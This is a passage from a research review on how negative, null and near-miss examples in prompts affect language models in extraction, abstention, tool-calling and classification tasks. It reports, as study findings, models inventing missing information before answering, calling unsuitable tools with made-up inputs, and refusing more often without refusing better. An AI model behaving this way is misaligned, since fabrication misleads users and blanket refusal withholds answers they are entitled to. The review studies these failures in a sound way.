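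Retrieval made an even larger difference for relations. Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-RE*, tested text-davinci-003 on four datasets with very different shares of null cases. In one version, they drew examples at random but spread them over the labels. In another, they first trained a smaller model called PURE on the task and then used its internal representations to find similar examples. The table gives the F1 scores:

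| Dataset | Null cases | Random examples | Retrieved examples | PURE alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | 17.4% | 70.0% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| TACRED | 79.4% | 32.5% | 72.1% | 69.7% |
| SciERC | 90.2% | 17.9% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| ACE05 | 95.6% | 9.0% | 68.7% | 70.1% |

With random examples, scores were lower on datasets with a larger share of null cases. The datasets also differ in subject and number of relations, so this alone doesn't show that null cases caused the difference. But Wan and colleagues also ran SemEval and SciERC without null cases, and found that including them lowered the scores, more so on SciERC. Spreading the examples evenly over the labels probably made this worse. SciERC has seven relations and a null label, so an even spread gives about three null examples out of 25, although nine in ten inputs need a null output.

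With examples retrieved by PURE, the language model scored slightly higher than PURE itself on three of the four datasets. But PURE was trained on thousands of labelled examples, including the null ones, and recognised null cases better than the language model did. When PURE retrieves several null examples for an input, it in effect gives the language model its own prediction that the input is probably null. The improvement in separating null inputs from others therefore came largely from PURE, and a shop with only a few dozen labelled messages couldn't expect the same improvement.

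The language model still recognised fewer null cases than models trained on the full data. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the vague meaning of "no relation". Two things in a text are often related in a way that isn't on the list, and the model tends to pick a listed relation anyway. For example, a customer might mention a kettle and a toaster because they arrived in the same parcel, but a shop that wants to match products with faults has no label for this. As a partial remedy, the researchers had the model explain each example's label, including why a null example fitted none of the relations. This raised F1 by 0.6 to 2.4 points.

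Another way to reduce false reports is to keep most empty inputs away from the language model. In Ma and colleagues' system, a small trained model classifies the cases it is confident about, most of which are negative. The language model receives only the remaining 0.5% to 10%, as multiple-choice questions with "none" among the options. With InstructGPT, this raised F1 by an average of 2.4 points over the small model alone.

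The researchers also removed the filter, so GPT-4 had to judge every case from a prompt without examples. F1 fell from 73.8% to 59.9% on relations, from 62.4% to 12.5% on named entities and from 66.5% to 5.4% on events. F1 fell more on tasks with a higher ratio of negative to positive cases, which was 3.0 for relations, 5.9 for named entities and 38.2 for events.

Slightly newer models remained well behind trained ones at finding entities. In *OpenNER 1.0*, Palen-Michel, Pickering and colleagues (2024) tested two models with 32 billion parameters on datasets in 52 languages, with five examples per prompt. Both averaged an F1 of about 61%, compared with 85% for the best trained model. These averages don't separate missed entities from false ones, so null cases may explain only part of the gap.

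### Paired examples in later models

*Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested three somewhat newer models on 147 Turkish sentences, and its results make it possible to separate the threshold from discrimination. A third of the sentences contained a light verb construction, such as "Ali gave Ayşe inspiration", meaning he inspired her. Another third used the same verbs literally, as in "Ali gave Ayşe a pen", and the rest were unrelated sentences. The prompts had either no examples, one positive and one negative example for the verb in question, or such pairs for several verbs. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the error counts.

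| Model | Examples | Constructions missed (of 49) | False positives (of 98) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | none | 46 | 3 | 0.33 |
| | one pair | 8 | 18 | 1.88 |
| | several pairs | 7 | 16 | 2.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | none | 43 | 11 | 0.05 |
| | one pair | 25 | 2 | 2.02 |
| | several pairs | 14 | 7 | 2.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 49 | 3 | undefined |
| | one pair | 6 | 61 | 0.85 |
| | several pairs | 6 | 43 | 1.32 |

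The counts suggest that examples helped the models distinguish the constructions from other sentences, although the paper concludes that examples mainly change how readily a model answers "yes". Without examples, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5 14B could hardly make this distinction, and a single pair of examples raised d′ to about 2. The d′ values without examples are imprecise because the models rarely answered "yes", but the rise is too large to be explained by that imprecision. For Qwen, a pair reduced both false positives and false negatives, which a change in how readily it answers "yes" can't do.

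Going from one pair to several had a different effect on Qwen. It missed 11 fewer constructions and made 5 more false positives, but d′ stayed the same, so this looks like a pure threshold shift.

With one example pair, Llama 3.1 8B went from never reporting a construction to wrongly answering "yes" for 26 of the 49 unrelated sentences and 35 of the 49 literal ones. Using pairs for several verbs reduced these false positives from 61 to 43.

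Every pair adds a positive and a negative example, so these results don't show what the negative examples did by themselves. The positive examples may have improved d′ by making clear what counts as a light verb construction. In the GPT-3 experiment, which added only a null example, discrimination barely improved. GPT-OSS-20B dates from 2025 and the other two models from 2024, and all three are small by current standards.

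Many false extractions happen because a model concludes too much from the text. In *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*, Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026) used two models from 2024 to label medical passages with concepts from a large catalogue, including concepts that a passage only implies. They examined 104 apparent false positives in 20 passages. The model had overgeneralised from the context or inferred more than the passage supported in 59 of the false positives, and single words had triggered another 11. A similar error in the shop would be extracting "refund request" from "My parcel came nine days late" because customers with late parcels often want their money back. A clear null example, such as the question about the green lamp, is unlikely to prevent this error.

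In 18 of the 104 cases, the passage did support the concept and the human annotators had left it out, so the true false-positive rate was lower than the measured one. A team that finds many false extractions should check some by hand before adding null examples, which might otherwise teach the model to repeat the annotators' omissions.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check the suggested concepts in three steps, the last of which used a summary of the annotation guidelines. On the harder of their two datasets, precision rose from 6.3% to 20.3% and recall fell from 62.4% to 40.1%. For every 100 concepts that should have been found, false reports fell from about 928 to 157 and correct ones from 62 to 40. The checks partly separated false reports from correct ones, removing 83% of the false reports but also 36% of the correct ones.

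### Absent or not reported

A single null output can combine cases that a user needs to keep apart. In the shop's prompt, "I don't want a refund" and "Do you sell this lamp in green?" both get the output "none". In a medical record, a note that the patient has no fever gives information that a note without any mention of fever doesn't. Extraction from such notes therefore often uses the labels "present", "absent" and "not reported", and a prompt that shows all three needs negative examples that rule out the symptom and others that don't mention it.

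Spiero, Rijk and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, used these labels for the notes of 2,000 Dutch patients with lower respiratory tract infections. Fever was present in 25.1% of the notes, absent in 33.2% and not reported in 41.7%. For confusion, the shares were 1.0%, 2.1% and 96.9%. A random sample of 100 notes would contain about one that reports confusion and two that rule it out, so a prompt writer would have to search for examples of both.

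The researchers tested two small models in prompts with one, two or three examples. For most symptoms, the models gave every note the same label, however many examples they saw, so their average recall over the three labels was 0.33 (1 for the repeated label and 0 for the other two). The repeated label often wasn't the most common one. A model that always answered "not reported" for confusion would have an average F1 of about 0.33 over the three labels, but the models' average across all symptoms was only 0.08.

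When the researchers trained the same models directly on 1,600 labelled notes, the average F1 was 0.74 for one and 0.69 for the other. The task was therefore feasible, but the models were poorly suited to prompts because they were designed to represent text rather than generate it. The researchers had to add a component to produce words. The result is weak evidence of how a current large model would handle the three labels.

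GPT-3.5-turbo, a more suitable model, made a different error in a simpler version of the task. It often reported concepts that the text didn't mention. In *Mining Clinical Notes for Physical Rehabilitation Exercise Information*, Sivarajkumar, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked it whether descriptions of exercises for stroke patients mentioned each of 82 concepts, such as the knee or balance training. Without examples, its average recall was 0.80 and its precision was 0.33. With two positive and two negative examples per concept, recall was 0.82 and precision was 0.27. The negative examples didn't stop the false reports, and there were probably slightly more of them.

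The effect seems to have depended on how common a concept was. Average F1 over all 82 concepts fell slightly, from 0.37 to 0.35, but on the 37 more common ones it rose from 0.43 to 0.50. It must therefore have fallen on the rarer ones, from roughly 0.32 to 0.23. The prompt's even split of two positive and two negative examples may have made rare concepts seem more common than they were. More negative examples might have corrected this, but the study didn't vary the split.

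## Can examples teach a model when not to answer or not to call a tool?

Suppose the shop builds an assistant that answers customers from the shop's written returns policy. A customer asks whether she can return an opened bag of coffee, but the policy doesn't mention food. The assistant should say that it can't tell, which is usually called abstention. The assistant can also call a tool, a program that looks up the delivery date for an order number. If another customer asks whether a lamp comes in green, this tool can't help, so the assistant shouldn't call it. In tests of tool use, this skill is called irrelevance detection.

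A model should hold back an answer or a tool call when something is missing, just as it should return a null output in an extraction task. Here the missing thing is an answer or a suitable tool, and the model can't check for either from the customer's message alone. A model can also easily score well on half of either test just by shifting its threshold. An assistant that declines every question never gives a wrong answer, and one that never calls a tool never makes an unnecessary call.

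### One unanswerable example

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of a single example most clearly. It gave three models a passage and a question, and checked whether they declined to answer when the passage didn't contain the answer. The models, Flan-T5-XXL, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, had 11 to 30 billion parameters and are long out of date.

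Each few-shot prompt had two examples, and in the ordinary version both questions had answers. The researchers replaced one example with an unanswerable question and a null output such as "unanswerable", added an instruction to reply that way when necessary, or did both. The table gives the F1 for detecting unanswerable questions. The last column, calculated from the make-up of each test set, is the F1 of a model that always declines.

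| Dataset | Model | Ordinary prompt | Unanswerable example | Instruction | Both | Always declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Flan-T5 | 52.6 | 88.7 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 66.7 |
| | Flan-UL2 | 67.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 92.5 | 66.7 |
| | OPT-IML | 10.0 | 58.1 | 75.0 | 79.3 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | Flan-T5 | 8.6 | 81.9 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 81.6 |
| | Flan-UL2 | 20.6 | 79.7 | 82.3 | 83.7 | 81.6 |
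| | OPT-IML | 11.1 | 61.0 | 81.9 | 85.0 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | Flan-T5 | 13.6 | 51.3 | 74.2 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| | Flan-UL2 | 14.5 | 59.0 | 71.3 | 72.1 | 57.4 |
| | OPT-IML | 4.9 | 8.4 | 14.1 | 27.5 | 57.4 |

Adding one unanswerable example raised every score, usually by a lot, but the instruction alone did better in all nine comparisons. Adding the example to the instruction gained at most 1.4 points for the two Flan models and between 3 and 13 for OPT-IML. The example may have helped partly because it showed the models a null output, which the ordinary prompt never mentioned.

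The Natural Questions scores are less impressive than they look, because about 69% of the test questions were unanswerable. A model that always declined would score about as well as the Flan models did with the extra example. The Flan models didn't decline everything, however. With both the example and the instruction, Flan-T5 still answered 55.5% of the answerable questions exactly right, down from 66.3%. SQuAD 2.0 has about as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones, so a model has to tell them apart to score near 92. Even so, the share of answerable SQuAD questions that OPT-IML answered exactly right fell from 83.0% to 69.6%.

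The Flan models' internal states probably distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions even with an ordinary prompt. Slobodkin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict whether a question was answerable from a model's internal state at the first word of its output. For Flan-UL2 on SQuAD, the classifier's F1 was 90.4 with an ordinary prompt and 89.9 with one that mentioned unanswerable questions. With no examples in the prompt, the same change in wording raised the F1 of the model's own answers from 46.3 to 92.3. The wording therefore seems to have changed how readily the model declined to answer, rather than how well its internal state separated the two kinds of question. OPT-IML on MuSiQue was an exception, since the classifier's F1 rose from 75.5 to 84.9.

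### More refusals or better ones?

Without a passage to check, a model has to judge whether it knows the answer. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions that even strong models often get wrong. They wrote four prompts with ten examples each. In the standard versions, none, one, four or six of the examples had the output "UNANSWERED".

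To find out whether a model refuses the right questions, they proposed a measure called the Refusal Index. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. An index of 1 means that the model is always more likely to refuse a question the more likely it is to get it wrong, and 0 means that refusals have nothing to do with difficulty. Estimating it takes three steps:

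1. Ask every question with a prompt that allows refusals.
2. Ask the refused questions again with a prompt that demands an answer.
3. Count how many refused and answered questions the model got right and wrong, and find the correlation that best explains the four counts. This step assumes that the tendencies to refuse and to err are linked in the way two correlated normal variables are.

The index is useful because accuracy on answered questions can rise even if refusals are no better targeted. Suppose that a model would get 500 of 1,000 questions right if it had to answer them all, and that its index is 0.34, roughly what Qwen3-32B scored on SimpleQA. Under the assumption in step 3, more refusals would have this effect:

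| Questions refused | Correct answers | Correct share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 50% |
| 100 | 474 | 53% |
| 500 | 308 | 62% |

When the model refuses half the questions, 500 in all, it looks more reliable, but it would have answered 192 of the refused questions correctly. If it had refused 500 at random, it would have answered 250 of those correctly, so its refusals are better than chance but far from perfect.

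The experiment produced much the same pattern. Pan and colleagues compared the most and least cautious prompts on five models and expressed each change as a share of the average over all four prompts. The refusal rate rose by 98% of its average, and the share of all questions answered correctly fell by 80% of its average. For example, a refusal rate that averaged 50% would rise by 49 percentage points. The share of answered questions that were correct rose by 49%, while the Refusal Index rose by only 7%. On average, the models refused more often without getting much better at choosing which questions to refuse. Changes in the index ranged from −19% for one Qwen model to +42% for Gemma 3 12B, whose refusals may have become better targeted.

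The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, because the instruction changed along with them. The most cautious prompt had six "UNANSWERED" examples and also an instruction to prefer that answer to risking a mistake. The prompt with no such examples had an instruction to answer only if confident, while the prompt with four allowed "reasonable guesses from partial information". If the prompt with four examples produced more refusals than the prompt with none, as the researchers intended, its wording is unlikely to be the reason, which hints that the examples mattered.

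The examples were also poorly suited to teaching a model which questions to refuse. One prompt gives "2008" as the year Baleka Mbete became South Africa's deputy president, while the most cautious prompt gives "UNANSWERED" for the same question. Nothing about the question explains the difference. Whether "UNANSWERED" is correct depends on what a particular model knows, so to write correct negative examples, a prompt writer would first have to test questions on that model and keep the ones it gets wrong. Such examples might show the model what kind of question it tends to get wrong, but the study didn't try this.

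### Missing information and reasoning

A question can also be unanswerable for everyone. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions across 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on taste. Others leave out essential information, such as asking how much medicine to give a dog without stating its weight. The researchers also made some by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems.

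The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and mainly measured recall, here the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than small ones. Two models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Abstention fell even on mathematics, where the same training had improved the answers. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

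Adding a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) improved abstention in both kinds of model without much loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models' performance.

### "No" and "unknown"

Abstaining is also a mistake when the absence of information answers the question. Suppose someone asks the shop's assistant whether any customer has complained about the lamp. If the assistant has the complete list of complaints and the lamp isn't on it, the answer is no. But if it has only a summary of the week's main complaints, it can't tell.

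Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, built 2,500 pairs of cases around this distinction. The two cases in a pair have the same question and facts, but describe the source differently. In one pair, the question is whether a conference published a paper with certain words in its title, and none of the three listed titles contains them. The correct answer is "no" if the list comes from the conference's "master index" and "unknown" if it comes from a "highlights digest". In other pairs, the list is complete but covers too little, such as only the conference's main track.

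The researchers tested three fairly small recent models. A basic prompt asked for one of the two labels, and a second added rules about when each label was justified. A third version added an instruction to choose "unknown" when in doubt, and a fourth added a request to reason step by step. The d′ values in the table, calculated from the error rates, measure how well a model separated the two kinds of case.

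| Model | Prompt | Wrongly said "no" | Wrongly said "unknown" | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | basic | 37.2% | 21.6% | 1.11 |
| | rules | 26.9% | 13.2% | 1.73 |
| | rules and caution | 13.0% | 30.6% | 1.63 |
| | rules and reasoning | 27.9% | 4.4% | 2.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | basic | 40.8% | 11.8% | 1.42 |
| | rules | 13.3% | 19.6% | 1.97 |
| | rules and caution | 12.1% | 21.7% | 1.95 |
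| | rules and reasoning | 12.4% | 7.8% | 2.57 |
| Gemma-4-12B | basic | 76.0% | 0.9% | 1.66 |
| | rules | 44.6% | 5.4% | 1.74 |
| | rules and caution | 31.0% | 6.8% | 1.99 |
| | rules and reasoning | 24.8% | 4.9% | 2.34 |

With the basic prompt, all three models answered "no" too often. Instructing them to be cautious mostly reduced one type of error in Qwen while increasing the other, and Qwen's d′ fell slightly. The instruction hardly affected Haiku, but it made Gemma somewhat better at telling the cases apart. Min and colleagues conclude that prompting often replaces one type of error with the other. That fits the cautious instruction better than step-by-step reasoning, which raised d′ in every model.

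But reasoning barely helped when only the type of source revealed that a list was incomplete, as with the highlights digest. Even with rules and reasoning, Haiku correctly answered "unknown" in 22.1% of these cases, Qwen in 16.0% and Gemma in 6.7%. Tests on real conference proceedings showed a similar weakness. With the same prompt, Haiku correctly answered "unknown" 98.1% of the time when it saw the full index of only one of two collections, but 27.8% of the time when it saw some of the titles from both.

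None of these prompts contained examples. A shop that needs both answers could show the model the same list of complaints twice, once described as a complete record, with the output "no", and once described as a summary, with the output "unknown". Whether this would work better than written rules is an open question.

### When no tool fits

In a test of irrelevance detection, a model is given only unsuitable tools and passes if it calls none of them. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, using the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for tool use. Leading models at the time, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 80.2%, which means they called an unsuitable tool in about one case in five. Open-source models averaged 62.5%.

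The same study also looked at tools that fit the task but aren't needed. On school-level mathematics problems that they could usually solve unaided, the leading models called tools an average of 0.53 times per problem, barely less than the 0.58 times on problems they usually failed. Their accuracy on the easy problems fell from 93.2% without tools to 86.4% with them. Some of this drop may be a statistical artefact. The researchers classed problems as easy because the model had done well on them without tools, and some of those successes were probably luck that wouldn't repeat in a second run.

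*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) notes that the tools in the Berkeley irrelevance test often have little to do with the question, which makes the mismatch easy to spot. Its own benchmark uses tools that are more closely related to the question. For example, a user requests a student's grades when the only tool searches student records. The benchmark also tests what the model does instead of calling a tool. The model can call a tool, ask for missing information, admit that it can't help, or answer directly. Answering directly is always wrong because every question needs outside information.

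The second option covers a partial case. A customer writes, "My order was due last Friday and still isn't here. When will it come?" The shop's delivery tool can look this up, but it needs an order number, which the customer hasn't given. The assistant should ask for the number, because a model that calls the tool without it has to make one up.

The models in the study, all from 2024, often got this wrong. When no tools were available, Llama 3.1 8B still preferred a tool call for 67% of the questions, compared with 23% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 9% for the largest xLAM model, which was built for tool use. GPT-4o did so for 26% of a smaller sample. Qwen and xLAM models often avoided an unsuitable call, but then answered directly or asked for more information when they should have said they couldn't help.

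Ross and colleagues didn't include examples in the prompt where making no call was correct, and the irrelevance scores from 2026 compare models rather than prompts. Neither result shows whether a shop could reduce unnecessary calls by adding the green lamp question to its examples.

### Training models not to call

Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, gives some idea of what large numbers of no-call examples can do. Ross and colleagues trained two small models on ordinary tool-use data, in which calling a tool is usually right. They then tried two ways of adding questions where the model should ask for more information or admit that no tool fits. One trained the models on the correct response. The other, preference training, trained them to favour a correct response over an incorrect one to the same question.

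| Model | Training | Correct calls when a tool fits | No call when none fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | ordinary | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| | correct responses added | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| | preference training | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B | ordinary | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| | correct responses added | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| | preference training | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Adding correct responses made both models much better at avoiding unsuitable calls, but they also made fewer correct ones. They seem, at least partly, to have become less willing to call tools in general. Preference training reduced unsuitable calls further, with a smaller loss of correct calls. The 8B model lost none, so it must have become better at telling when a call was suitable. The no-call questions may not explain all of this improvement, because half of the preference data contrasted correct tool calls with faulty ones to protect the models' ability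 to make calls.

The researchers made easy negative examples by pairing tools at random with unrelated questions. Adding these to the 4B model's training data improved its When2Call score, but the model no longer called tools often enough.

Zeng and colleagues used preference training to reduce unneeded tool calls in mathematics, contrasting correct solutions that used few calls with solutions that used too many. Tool overuse fell by 82.8% in a 32-billion-parameter model, and accuracy rose by 3%. A few examples in a prompt may do much less. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on skewed reviews, training on one-sided data created a strong bias, while eight one-sided examples in a prompt had only a small effect.

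## Do near misses and partly matching examples help more than clear negatives?

Most wrong rules for "refund request" still correctly label a clear negative, such as a question about a green lamp. A negative example that closely resembles a positive one contradicts more of these rules. In prompting experiments, examples from near the boundary have usually beaten randomly chosen ones by a few percentage points. Their advantage over examples that simply resemble the new input is less consistent.

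### Winston's arch

The near miss goes back to Patrick Winston, who in 1970 studied how a program could learn concepts such as "arch" from arrangements of toy blocks. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) retells the example. An arch has at least two pillars with a roof on top. A tower of cubes differs from an arch in so many ways that a learner can't tell which difference matters. Two touching pillars with a roof on top fail to be an arch only because there is no gap between them. If the learner's description of the blocks records whether they touch, it can infer from this near miss that an arch needs a gap.

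The shop can apply the same idea to its prompt. Suppose the prompt contains "The kettle leaks. Please refund me." with the output "refund request". At least four wrong rules fit this example. The table shows which of them the shop would exclude by adding one more message with the output "none".

| Added message | Every message counts | Reporting a problem with a product is enough | Asking the shop to put a problem right is enough | Mentioning money back is enough |
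|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear negative: "Do you sell this lamp in green?" | excluded | still fits | still fits | still fits |
| Near miss: "The kettle leaks. Please send me another one." | excluded | excluded | excluded | still fits |
| Partial example: "The jacket is too small. Could I get my money back if I returned it?" | excluded | excluded | still fits | excluded |

The near miss and the partial example together exclude all four rules, so the lamp question adds nothing. However, which rules the partial example excludes depends on its label. If the shop counts such questions and labels the jacket message "refund request", the example contradicts the narrower rule that the customer must actually ask for the money.

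A near miss tests only one condition. In Rabold and colleagues' family example, a grandmother shows that a grandfather has to be male, and a grandson shows that the relation has to run in the right direction. A definition with several conditions needs a near miss for each, as in the teaching sequence for conjunctions described earlier.

Rabold and colleagues also point out that what counts as a minimal change depends on the domain. For text, the smallest change in words may not be the most useful. Inserting "don't" into "Please refund me" adds only one word, but it mainly shows the model how to treat negation. Qiu and colleagues found that many negated examples can make smaller models worse on ordinary sentences. Asking for another kettle changes more words, but it tests a distinction that customers often make.

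### How much can contrast save?

Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, calculated how many fewer questions a learner needs to ask if a teacher adds contrasting examples. The learner picks an input and asks for its label. The teacher gives the label, along with an input that has the opposite label and differs from the learner's input in as few features as possible.

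Suppose a message can have four features: it asks for money back, it concerns an item from this shop, it mentions a late delivery, and its tone is angry. The learner doesn't know which of these features a message must have to count as a refund request, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible rules. The learner asks about a message with none of the features. The teacher answers "none" and adds the closest refund request, a calm message that asks for money back for an item from this shop and doesn't mention a late delivery.

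The labels alone fit three rules: asking for money back is enough, having bought the item here is enough, or a refund request needs both. If asking for money back were enough, the teacher could have shown a closer message with only that feature. The same is true of having bought the item here, so the learner can conclude that a refund request needs both. With m features, the learner needs only one question, compared with m if the teacher gives only labels.

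Contrast helps much less with some other rules. Under a parity rule, where an odd number of relevant features makes the label "present", changing any relevant feature flips the label. A teacher can change the same feature every time and reveal nothing about the others, so the learner still needs at least m − 1 questions for m features. Rules with exceptions can be harder still. For example, a shop might label a message "present" if it asks for money back or disputes a charge, unless it is about a gift card. Mansouri and colleagues proved that the worst case for this class of rules takes at least 2^(m−2) − 1 questions, or 255 for ten features, even with the closest contrasts.

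The savings in the theorems are a poor guide to what a near miss will do in a prompt, because the proofs assume that the learner knows how the teacher picks the contrasts. Mansouri and colleagues consider this realistic for software that searches for programs, where one designer controls both teacher and learner, but often too strong elsewhere. A language model reading a prompt doesn't choose the questions, and it may not treat a near miss as the closest possible contrast. The small transformers that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained benefited from carefully chosen examples only if their training had included such examples.

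### Pairs of edited examples

*Comparable Demonstrations Are Important in In-Context Learning* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of near misses in a prompt. Its "comparable demonstrations" are pairs of texts that differ by a minimal edit and have opposite labels. In one pair, the review "I like this movie, I never get tired of watching it" becomes "I hate this movie, I am very tired of watching it". The pairs came from an existing hand-edited dataset.

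The researchers first tested what task OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo inferred from the examples. They showed it four labelled film reviews and asked it to write an instruction that could have produced the labels. They repeated this 100 times for each selection method and judged the instructions by hand. Edited pairs produced better instructions than random reviews. With ordinary examples, the model sometimes wrote an instruction that was too narrow, such as judging reviews of comedies, or too vague, such as giving an overall evaluation of the text.

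They then measured accuracy on 500 reviews from each of three sources. All the examples came from IMDb, a film site, so the Yelp and Amazon reviews test whether the model can apply the rule to other subjects. The table gives the results with twelve examples.

| Choice of examples | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.6% | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Most similar to the input | 96.3% | 83.8% | 81.6% |
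| Most similar within each label | 96.3% | 91.0% | 84.4% |
| Edited pairs, chosen at random | 95.4% | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| Edited pairs, most similar to the input | 96.4% | 93.8% | 90.2% |

The pairs made almost no difference on IMDb itself, but on the other two sources they raised accuracy by 3.4 and 5.4 points over random examples.

Pairs with opposite labels also balance the labels, which could explain some of the gain, but the third row suggests this isn't the only cause. Choosing the most similar examples within each label presumably balances the labels too. That method restored much of the accuracy that plain similarity had lost, but it remained 3.4 points behind the randomly chosen pairs on Yelp and 6.4 points behind on Amazon. So the contrast within each pair probably helped beyond its effect on label balance. However, Fan and colleagues report only accuracy, so part of the gain could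 still be a threshold shift.

The gains were smaller on a harder task, judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. With twelve examples, randomly chosen pairs scored 1.8 to 2.8 points higher than random examples, but with four they scored 1.2 points lower on texts from the same source as the examples. Differences this small could be due to chance, since the test had 500 items.

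These results suggest that edited pairs help the shop most when new messages differ from the examples, such as when it starts selling a new kind of product. Writing six pairs by hand takes little time. Fan and colleagues considered the effort of manual editing a limitation because they saw no way to automate it, but current models can draft such edits for a person to check.

### Letting the model's confusion choose the examples

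Which negative examples are difficult depends on the model. Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, therefore used the model's own answers to choose examples for each new input:

1. Retrieve labelled examples whose text resembles the input.
2. Ask the model to label the input without examples, and note its two most probable labels.
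3. Keep only retrieved examples whose correct label is one of those two.
4. Of these, keep the ones that the model gets wrong without examples.
5. Of these, keep the ones that the model assigned to the other of the two labels.

If "refund request" and "none" both seem likely labels for a message, the prompt includes similar messages for which the model has confused those two labels.

The researchers tested two sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM 2 on three English datasets with closely related labels: four kinds of sexist content (EDOS), five grades of sentiment in film reviews (SST), and 28 emotions, including neutral, in Reddit comments (GoEmotions). The table shows the gain in F1 over a baseline that uses retrieval alone, averaged over the datasets and over prompts with four and eight examples.

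| Filters applied | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label is one of the two likeliest | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| Model also got the example wrong | +3.3 | +1.1 |
| Wrong answer was also one of the two likeliest | +3.9 | +1.4 |

Retrieval was a weak baseline for the medium model, which scored about one point lower with retrieved examples than with none. Compared with the zero-shot prompt, the full method with four examples raised the medium model's score by 3.0 points and the large model's by 3.5.

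Part of the gain comes from a hint about the answer rather than from learning a boundary. Gao and colleagues note that the correct label is often among the model's two most likely labels, and that models are biased towards labels that appear in the prompt. Narrowing 28 emotions to two likely ones is therefore a strong hint. A shop with only two labels would get nothing from this hint, because those are always the two most likely. The remaining filters, which select examples that the model got wrong, added 2.0 points for the medium model but only 0.3 for the large one.

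*Misconfidence-based Demonstration Selection for LLM In-Context Learning* (2024) uses a related criterion, favoring examples where the model assigns a high probability to a wrong label. Either method could also move the threshold. If most of the shop's model's errors are refund requests that aren't there, the correct output for most of the messages it gets wrong is "none", and a prompt built from them will be one-sided. Tan and colleagues found that unexpected labels shift a model's answers more than expected ones do, so such a prompt could make the model miss real requests. Choosing equal numbers of false positives and missed requests would reduce this risk.

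### MarginSel

In *MarginSel*, Ambati, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) look for hard examples without using the model's probabilities. They ask the model to list every label that might apply to each training example and to the new input. They then choose training examples whose lists exactly match the new input's list. For the shop, if the model lists "refund request" and "complaint" as the possible labels for a message, they would choose examples for which it listed the same two labels. Examples whose correct labels are rare are more likely to be chosen, which offsets an uneven training set.

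The researchers tested four small models from 2023 and 2024 (Phi-3, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B) with two to ten examples per prompt. One dataset has patients' messages with five types of distorted thinking, another has medical abstracts on five subjects, and SST-5 has five grades of sentiment. The table gives F1 scores, averaged here over the models and five prompt sizes.

| Examples | Distorted thinking | Medical abstracts | SST-5 | All |
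|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.8 | 58.3 | 51.2 | 45.8 |
| Most similar to the input | 32.4 | 61.7 | 54.3 | 49.5 |
| Same candidate labels | 31.2 | 60.8 | 53.5 | 48.5 |
| Mixture of both | 32.8 | 63.0 | 53.6 | 49.8 |

Ambati and colleagues emphasise gains of 2 to 7 points over random examples. But examples that merely resembled the input did slightly better on average than examples with the same candidate labels, and beat them in 45 of 60 comparisons. The mixture won 37 of its 60 comparisons with similar examples, by an average of 0.3 points overall. (The nearest-neighbour scores on SST-5 are identical for Phi-3 and Mistral at every prompt size, which looks like a copying error. The paper describes the mixture as 90% hard examples, but the result rows for two models carry a setting that would mean 10%.)

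The paper compares the chosen examples to support vectors, the points near a boundary that determine where some classifiers draw it. As evidence, it reports that the model's internal representations of very negative and very positive reviews were 0.22 apart with MarginSel and 0.042 apart with random examples. However, these representations cover the whole prompt, and MarginSel chooses different examples for reviews with different labels. The representations would therefore be further apart even if the model had learned nothing about the boundary.

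The chosen examples also weren't always hard. Mistral-7B listed only one candidate label for 82.2% of the medical abstracts. Matching on a single label mostly finds texts that the model confidently puts in the same class. These texts are closer to clear positives than to near misses.

None of the three methods directly compares near misses with the same number of clear negatives. Fan and colleagues come closest, and their result favours close contrasts for inputs unlike the examples. A shop could run this comparison with two prompts that differ only in their four examples labelled "none". One prompt would use questions about lamps as clear negatives, and the other would use requests for repairs and replacements as near misses.

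### How to label a partial case

The shop has to decide how to label the jacket message before using it as an example. It could force a choice between "refund request" and "none", write a rule that covers such cases, or add a label such as "possible refund".

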